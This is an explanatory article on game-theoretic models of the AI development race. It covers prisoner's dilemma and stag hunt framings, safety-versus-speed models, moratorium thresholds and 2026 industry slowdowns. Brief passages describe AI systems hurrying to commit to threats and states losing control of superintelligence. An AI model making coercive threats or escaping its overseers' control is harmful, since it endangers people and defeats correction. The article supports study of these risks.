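# Strategic models of AI development: how they are built, and what they say about conflict and cooperation

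## What these models are and the game theory they use

A strategic model of AI development is a simplified game in which companies, states or AI systems make choices that affect one another, such as how fast to build more capable systems, when to release them, and whether to bargain, share or attack. The modeller writes down what each party wants, knows and can do, then works out what each will do. The modeller can also change one assumption, for example how quickly each side sees what the other is doing, and check whether the outcome changes. These models use game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

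Strategic modelling is closely related to scenario work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes four possible courses for AI development: an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project, light-touch regulation and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It also lists about 400 research questions, many of them about whether a given course would be stable. Researchers can use a strategic model to give a conditional answer to one such question, for instance that no state gains by breaking a halt as long as the others would find out within a month. The answer follows from the model's assumptions, but it is usually harder to establish whether those assumptions fit the world.

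### The parts of a game

A *player* is any party in the model that makes choices. A modeller can treat a company as one player even if it has thousands of staff and a divided board.

A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could come up, such as "keep developing until the rival stops, then stop too." A single choice, such as "stop," is a move. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until they choose to stop. A strategy in this model is a rule for when to stop, given any possible history of the race.

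A *payoff* is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. It can reflect profit, fear of a catastrophe, or concern for strangers, so "self-interest" in these models does not have to mean greed.

In a simple game, two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 2. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A's *best response* is the choice that gives A the most, given what B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore A's best response either way, and the same holds for B. Both racing is a *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, because neither developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both would be better off if both showed restraint, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either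 could then raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing.

### Three standard games

Those numbers make up a prisoner's dilemma. Most simple models in this field are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken, which differ in the order of four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the payoffs their usual names: R is the reward when both players cooperate, T is the temptation to defect alone, P is the punishment when both defect, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In AI models, cooperating usually means restraint and defecting means racing.

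| Game | Payoffs, best first | Equilibria without randomising | A case outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Two suspects in separate cells: each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect | Group work that succeeds only if everyone pitches in |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects and the other gives way | Two drivers heading straight at each other |

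The textbook *Making Good Choices* uses group work as an example of a stag hunt. A student who trusts the others to stay in the group wants to stay too, but a student who hears that others have left has good reason to leave. Doubt about the other player is the obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt, whereas removing that doubt would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who knows that the other will show restraint still does better by racing.

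The trust needed to cooperate in a stag hunt depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Suppose R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so A should hold back if p is above 0.5. If being left behind is worse, with S = −3, the payoffs keep the same order and the game is still a stag hunt, but A should hold back only if p is above 0.8. A modeller who has established only the order of the payoffs can therefore list the equilibria in the table but can say little about which one players will reach when they are unsure of each other.

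Chicken has another equilibrium, in which both players randomise. With T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, each driver goes straight half the time, and they crash in a quarter of their meetings. Lowering the crash payoff to P = −10 means each goes straight only one time in twelve, and they crash on average once in 144 meetings. A worse catastrophe makes both players more careful, but some risk remains.

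The same two companies can move from one game to another as the technology changes. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma if both firms would still prefer both stopping to both continuing. When the risk is relatively high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, which makes the game a stag hunt.

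### Repetition, discounting and the hazard rate

Developers deal with each other more than once, as do the players in a *repeated game*, who play the same game many times and remember earlier rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with a prisoner's dilemma's payoffs 100 times in a row in early 1950, and the two men often cooperated. Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects in one round risks losing the other's cooperation in later rounds.

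*Discounting* describes how much less players value future payoffs than present ones. Suppose that a payoff in the next round is worth d times the same payoff now, and that each developer is restrained until the other races, then races for ever. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers above, restraint brings 2 in every round, while racing brings 3 once and 1 in every later round. Restraint is worth at least as much in total if d is at least one half, so patient players can sustain restraint in a game where impatient ones cannot. This requires an open-ended game. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

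The *hazard rate* is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 5% a year gives about a 61% chance of avoiding disaster for ten years. A steady income of 1 a year, discounted at rate r = 5%, has a present value of 1/r, or 20. If there is also a 5% hazard λ of losing the income permanently, the value falls to 1/(r + λ), or 10. A danger that nobody can reduce therefore has the same effect as extra impatience, and it can make cooperation fail. If d is 0.6 but each round carries a 20% chance that the game ends in disaster, the effective weight on the next round is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is just too low to sustain restraint in the example above.

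In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms can do something about the hazard, since it comes from developing the technology and disappears once development stops. But the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. The decision to stop is a coordination problem because a firm that stops alone gives up profit and still faces the danger its rival creates.

### Where the approach comes from

Economists developed much of this game theory to study patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work from 1979, when Glenn Loury modeled how the number of competitors affects the speed of research if each firm makes a single choice of how much to invest. In 1982, Jennifer Reinganum let firms commit to spending plans that vary over time. Fudenberg and co-authors in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987, studied firms that watch each other's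 progress and respond to it, so a firm that is behind may become discouraged or overtake the leader. The AI models add a disaster that the winner and loser share, so the main question becomes how far firms develop the technology before they stop, rather than who wins and how fast, as in the patent models.

These models have a second source in the study of war. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated deterrence and limited war as forms of bargaining, and showed that a side can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, if the other side sees it do so. Political scientists later applied the prisoner's dilemma and chicken to arms races and international crises. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied formal modelling to AI itself, using a model in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

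Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, introduced conflict in the stronger sense, including threats and war. "Transformative" here means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Center works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, and it regards conflict, especially strategic threats, as one of the likelier causes of such suffering. Most of the agenda's questions also matter to people who don't share that priority but want to avoid war.

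The agenda also sets how this literature uses "conflict" and "cooperation." Clifton, in the text published under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, defines cooperation failures as potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions between actors with powerful AI: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. In later work, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. Cooperation here means avoiding that kind of waste. It doesn't require goodwill, and two companies can compete hard for customers without any conflict in this sense.

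Clifton's example of waste is a war over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each of two countries, the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning, and each side loses 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 on average to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, and agree to award the territory by a single draw from it, the draw is worth 60 to the stronger country and 40 to the weaker. Both do better than they would by fighting, so there must be some other reason for rational opponents to go to war. The agenda gives two possible reasons. One side may be unable to commit to the settlement, or it may have private information that it has reason to misrepresent.

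Much of the agenda is about how AI would affect those obstacles. A player that can prove it will keep a promise can make more deals, but the same ability makes threats more dangerous. In chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, so both drivers have a reason to do it early, and if both do it they crash. Clifton sees a similar danger if AI systems, or the people overseeing them, hurry to commit to threats. Openness can reduce this danger or add to it. A country that monitors its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, but being watched also gives the rival more reason to commit, just as a driver has little reason to throw out the wheel unless the other driver can see it.

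The agenda leaves open which distribution of power is safest. A single dominant actor would have no rivals left to fight, but research on international relations does not support a simple preference for concentrated power, and trying to concentrate it could contribute to an arms race. Clifton also grants that the framework may describe AI systems, or institutions that combine people and AI, poorly, because they may act on a mix of habits and rules of thumb that no payoff function captures.

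### Why the question is practical in late 2026

In January 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers discussed slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wished it would take five to ten years for AI to surpass people, but he expected one or two. He said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that Hassabis, when asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, answered "I think so."

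A much-repeated line from Davos, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," may be misattributed. Both Transformer and Fudenberg and Koh credit it to Amodei. The Forum's transcript, which was made with speech recognition and carries a warning about errors, attributes it to Hassabis, replying to the moderator's closing hope that progress would take a little longer. The edited transcript that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315* also attributes it to Hassabis. An error here would matter little, because Amodei said elsewhere in the session that he would prefer more time.

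The statements are weaker evidence about which game the companies are playing than they seem. Transformer called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh take the remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which is a stag hunt. But players in both games prefer joint restraint to joint racing, and Hassabis's "I think so" establishes only that preference. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether his company would still hold back if everyone else had stopped and it could win by carrying on. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma with China, but he was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could settle matters between themselves, so the same company may well be in different games with different rivals.

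By late 2026 companies were making these decisions. In September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their systems. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, endorsed the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and cites an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving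 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and whether a company can accept losing that much depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

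## Choosing the players, the choices and the payoffs

Before solving a model, a modeller decides who the players are, what each player can do and how much it values each outcome. These decisions can determine the result. Researchers who disagree over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt mostly disagree about payoffs, and small changes to the payoffs in one example can turn one game into the other.

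### Who plays

Most of the models discussed here have two players, usually the United States and China. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that companies follow whatever strategy their country sets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses two states, because so few have the computing power and talent to compete. States are the natural players for questions about treaties, chip exports or war, but questions about release dates or safety spending should be modeled with companies, which keep much of the profit from a risky release and bear only part of the harm.

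Treating a country as one player leaves out its internal politics. Roussel and colleagues give the example of a US ruling party that focuses on winning the next presidential election and may act against the country's long-term interest. Leaders also have personal stakes. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, pointed out that fast AI development could determine whether a leader dies of old age.

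Smaller powers belong in the model if they can help or hinder the leaders. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes nations that build up their own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, or degrade a rival's. It mentions that Iran targeted data centres with drones, which suggests that a country can affect the race without competing in it. More players also make agreement harder in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and Roussel and colleagues expect the same in theirs.

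### What they choose

The simplest choice to model is how fast to develop AI. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country accelerates by giving less priority to reducing risk, so speed and safety effort are a single choice. If a model separates the two, a developer can spend more on safety without stopping development. Roussel and colleagues leave out this middle option, but they expect it to be the best one under some narrow conditions.

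If a developer can build a system without deploying it, the model needs to treat deployment as a separate choice. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the blog post, denies that the two can be separated for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that if AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, making AGI is the same action as "firing" it. A modeller who lets players choose only whether to build has accepted Ash's view.

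The effect of sharing depends on what players share. Safety research can make every project less dangerous, while shared or stolen capabilities narrow the leader's advantage. Attack matters because a country that is losing a race may have options besides speeding up. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but that both end up sabotaging each other. A model in which countries choose only their speed could not produce that result.

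### What to track

| Variable | What it measures | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | How much better winning is than losing | If the loser does as well as the winner, there is little reason to race |
| Capability gap | How far the leader is ahead | A leader may be able to afford a pause that a follower cannot |
| Chance of disaster | How often racing ends in catastrophe | It sets how often the winner gets to enjoy the prize |
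| Cost of disaster | How bad the catastrophe is compared with the prize | A large enough cost can outweigh even a large prize |
| Added risk from a second racer | Whether two racers are more dangerous than one | It decides whether joining a race already under way makes sense |
| Visibility | What players know of each other's progress and promises | Nobody can respond to a breach they don't see |
| Time | When the AI arrives, and what players earn before then | It makes room for promises, punishment and changes of course |

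How modellers define the payoffs can matter a great deal. Armstrong and co-authors do not let the harm from a disaster exceed the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues allow this, because otherwise a player could never regard human extinction as much worse than coming second.

Models also differ in what causes the disaster. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the harm if either accelerates, even if the careful one develops AGI first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety. A careful country that keeps its lead therefore protects everyone in the second model but not in the first.

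### A worked example

Suppose two players each choose between pausing and racing. If both pause, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, they have equal chances of winning the 10, so each has an expected payoff of 5. Any race ends in disaster with probability q, in which case neither player gets the prize and each loses D.

| Outcome for one player | q = 0.1, D = 10 | q = 0.3, D = 20 |
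|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Both race | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 |
| It pauses alone | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 10 = −1 | 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 20 = −6 |

With the smaller danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing whether the rival pauses (8 against 5) or races (3.5 against −1), so both race and get 3.5, although both would get 5 if they both paused. With the larger danger, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does better by pausing if the rival pauses (5 against 1) and by racing if the rival races (−2.5 against −6).

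In the second case, a player joins the race because its own racing adds no danger. Suppose instead that a second racer raises q from 0.3 to 0.6. Two racers then get 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 20 = −10 each, while a player who pauses alone still gets −6. Pausing is best whatever the rival does, so neither player needs to trust the other. With D = 20, this happens when the second racer raises q above 0.44. If each project had an independent 30% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be 51%, which is above this threshold.

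The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the probability of disaster, q, is high enough to make racing alone worse than a joint pause. Let G be what a player gains by winning alone, compared with a joint pause, and L what it loses if disaster strikes, compared with the same pause. Racing alone is worse if q is above G/(G + L). Here G is 5 and L is D + 5, so the threshold is 25% when D = 10 and about 17% when D = 20.

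The payoff for a joint pause deserves as much attention as the payoff for a disaster. If a joint pause were worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because it delays medical advances, both players in the low-danger case would prefer racing together (3.5) to pausing together (3). Game theorists call this deadlock, and a treaty to pause would make both sides worse off by their own standards.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

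Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. A country that fell months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other might. Ash adds that a country left without AGI cannot retaliate, and concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

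Abraham and colleagues make the clearest formal case for this side. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that stays at the baseline speed while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which adds 3 to its expected payoff before subtracting c. If c is 2, it accelerates. If c is 4, it prefers to stay at the baseline as long as its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

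So despite its title, the RAND report supports the prisoner's dilemma only for one range of values. It also assumes that a second accelerating country adds no risk, which it lists as a limitation. If c stays at 2 but a second accelerating country adds 4 to the cost, each country wants to accelerate only if the other does not, and the game becomes chicken. The condition changes again if the game runs over several rounds and countries must stick to one speed until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, staying at the baseline in the c = 2 case requires ordinary AI to earn more than 1 extra per round at that speed. If the chance is 10%, about 0.11 extra is enough.

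The blog post answers Ash with the same kind of threshold as in the worked example. Compared with nobody building superintelligence, if doom is as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt only if the chance of doom exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so the fear of ending up at a rival's mercy cannot by itself create a prisoner's dilemma.

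That fear does raise the trust needed for a pause. In the stag hunt above, a player needs to think its rival is at least 47% likely to pause before it will pause too. If losing is worth −10 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 64%. Much of what Aschenbrenner and Ash say is about this danger. It is a good reason to doubt that a pause would hold without verification, but it doesn't show that a country would race even if it were sure its rival would pause.

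### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the same assumptions used to justify it. The first is that ASI, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race brings three dangers. A rival may start a war to prevent the advantage. The state may lose control of a system that can defeat any army, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even a system that stays under control would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

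They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their argument does not depend on goodwill. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10% chance of losing control, but that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, building is the safer choice. It would hold back if it thought China was less than 10% likely to build, so verification would have to assure it that the probability was below that level.

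The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that a state cares only about survival and so gains nothing from supremacy. In the worked example, a lone winner would then get 5, the same as from a joint pause, so any chance of disaster makes racing alone worse than a joint pause. If a state also wants to dominate its rivals, it has something to gain from supremacy, and the prisoner's dilemma can return. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei calling for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which sounds like more than survival. They can reply that war, loss of control and tyranny would reduce the value of supremacy, but whether these dangers reduce it enough depends on numbers that their argument doesn't provide.

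Their example numbers also don't fit the dilemma. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, a player facing a defector gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Swapping the two payoffs in each cell where only one player defects produces the game they describe, so this looks like a slip in the table.

### The moratorium model

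Roussel and colleagues let states value supremacy and ask how bad a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

The model has four variables: the capability gap, the winner's advantage W, the cost C of uncontrolled ASI, and technological uncertainty σ. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced avoids catastrophe with a probability s of only 0.85. Write r for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

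C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × r − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × r − 1.

For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the formulas give these thresholds, followed by two variations:

| Equal rivals | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
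| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, called Trust. If C is above 8.9, both pause, which is called Safe Harmony. A fourth possibility, Subversion, arises between unequal states when the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

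In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, equal states can sustain a joint pause when C = 2 and the other values are those in the first row. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the follower races and the leader races in response. If the leader's chance is 88%, it pauses while the follower races. These results differ from the paper's claim that the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are closely matched. Closing the gap could therefore help an agreement, although equal states also have more reason to race if each expects the other to.

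The more serious problem is how the model defines "pause". When both states pause, one of them still wins safely, so the moratorium works like a slower race without danger, in which equal rivals each expect half the prize. Under a real ban, neither would win and both would keep their present position. Suppose this position is worth v, and that a state which breaks the ban is certain to win. With W = 1, that state gets 0.85 − 0.15C, so the ban is stable if C is at least (0.85 − v)/0.15. This threshold is 2.3 if v is 0.5, and 4.3 if v is 0.2. Self-interest can still support a ban, but the cost of disaster has to be higher, and how high depends on how much states value the world without ASI.

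The meaning of σ has a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas. A higher σ favours a pause because it makes the winner harder to predict and racing less effective.

They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, as well as polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and new government safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but C is a ratio, so it rises only if fear of disaster grows faster than the perceived value of winning. They don't measure how the perceived value of winning has changed, though their introduction mentions Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment.

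### Does race language create the race?

Some critics object to describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how US officials and companies use the rivalry with China to argue against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should "outrace them in innovation". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, including the article's author, reports that technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

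In the worked example, this objection applies to the stag hunt but not to the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a player who thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause should pause too. If speeches about an unavoidable race lower that estimate to 40%, the player should race, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should race whatever its estimate. Mistakenly telling two players in a stag hunt that they are in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore harmful, because it can lead both of them to race.

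Modellers can reply that the competition is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's declared aim of global leadership. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which raises the same concern about race language, also concludes that a race had long existed in practice. A modeller cannot find the conditions for restraint without including the temptation to race. Still, the objection gives modellers a reason to report the whole range of games their assumptions allow, and to avoid naming a model after just one of them.

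## Modelling how much safety developers trade for speed

The two-choice games above leave out how much safety work a developer chooses to do if it keeps going. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this trade-off in 2013, and later models extend theirs or change one of its assumptions. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism.

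### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

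A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the others. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the win is safe, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This assumption puts all teams in the same position, so the modeller looks for a safety level s that no team would want to change if all the others chose it.

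Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if its capability was less than ε below the best rival's. Its capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The team therefore gains ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

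se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If μ is at least ne, the formula gives 1 or more, so teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne), which matches the paper's result.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. Each team then wins half the time, and half of its wins are safe, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team lowers s to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.5, it wins 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238. If it raises s to 0.6 instead, it wins 40.5% of the time and its expected payoff falls to 0.243.

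If both teams chose total safety, each would expect a payoff of 0.5, but either could then get 0.54 by cutting its own safety level to 0.82. If each team keeps choosing its best reply to the other's last choice, safety falls from 1 to 0.82, then to 0.70 and 0.62, and eventually settles at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of decline as a ratchet.

### What the parameters do

| Number of teams | Risk with μ = 1, e = 1 | Risk with μ = 1, e = 0.5 | Risk with μ = 4, e = 1 |
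|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The width μ sets how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. A team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability when μ = 1, but for only a quarter of it when μ = 4. Armstrong and colleagues expect μ to depend mostly on the technology, though they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

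More teams increase the danger because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. With five teams, each has a 20% chance of winning and so bears little of the expected cost of its own cuts, while the gain from a cut is the same as with two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers. In the first column, a merger that reduces five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, and one that reduces three to two lowers it from 67% to 50%. (If each team knows its own capability, adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk.)

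Enmity (e) is the parameter that people can most easily influence, for instance by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. It also reflects how bad a disaster is, since the model has no separate parameter for that. It equals how much worse losing to a rival is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1, and even ten teams with μ = 1 choose total safety. The 80% risk for five teams therefore applies to teams that would mind losing as much as a catastrophe. That may describe some rivals in a military contest, but it would be extreme for two companies in the same city.

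The zeros in the table also depend on the model's assumption that a team can remove all danger if it accepts the delay. If nobody knows how to do that, some danger remains however little the teams compete.

### More firms, more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion about the number of competitors, although it represents the tradeoff between safety and speed differently, without budgets.

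They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda argues that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

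For example, suppose a safe win is worth 10, doom means a loss of 30 for every firm, and any race has a 30% chance of doom. Even for a firm certain to win, achieving AGI is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. If four firms are already racing, a fifth expects −9 if it stays out and −7.6 if it joins, because joining gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize. It therefore joins, although all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. As in the earlier two-player example, added danger can reverse this. If the fifth firm's entry raised the chance of doom from 30% to more than about 34%, the firm would do better to stay out.

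In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms use part of them for safety. A regulator that restricts computing power therefore needs to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model also gives some reason to favour a cautious public project, which could lead private firms to take more care.

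A firm can benefit by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. The same is true in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, suppose one team commits to total safety before the other chooses. The other's best reply is a safety level of 0.82. The committed team wins a third of the time, but always safely, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. This is a stronger case for acting alone than the ratchet suggests, but it holds only if the rival sees and believes the commitment.

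### Compute prices and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price of computing power, or compute, changes. Each developer buys compute and uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety:

performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α × p^−θ

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. A and B measure how productive its spending is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute. The important parameter is θ. If it is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe.

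Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and compute becomes so cheap that a developer uses four times as much for each purpose. Performance doubles. The extra safety work would also double the odds of avoiding disaster, but if θ = 2, the higher performance divides them by four. Odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90% to 82%. If θ = 0.5, it rises to about 93%. For identical developers, cheaper compute reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction states this condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the algebra agree.)

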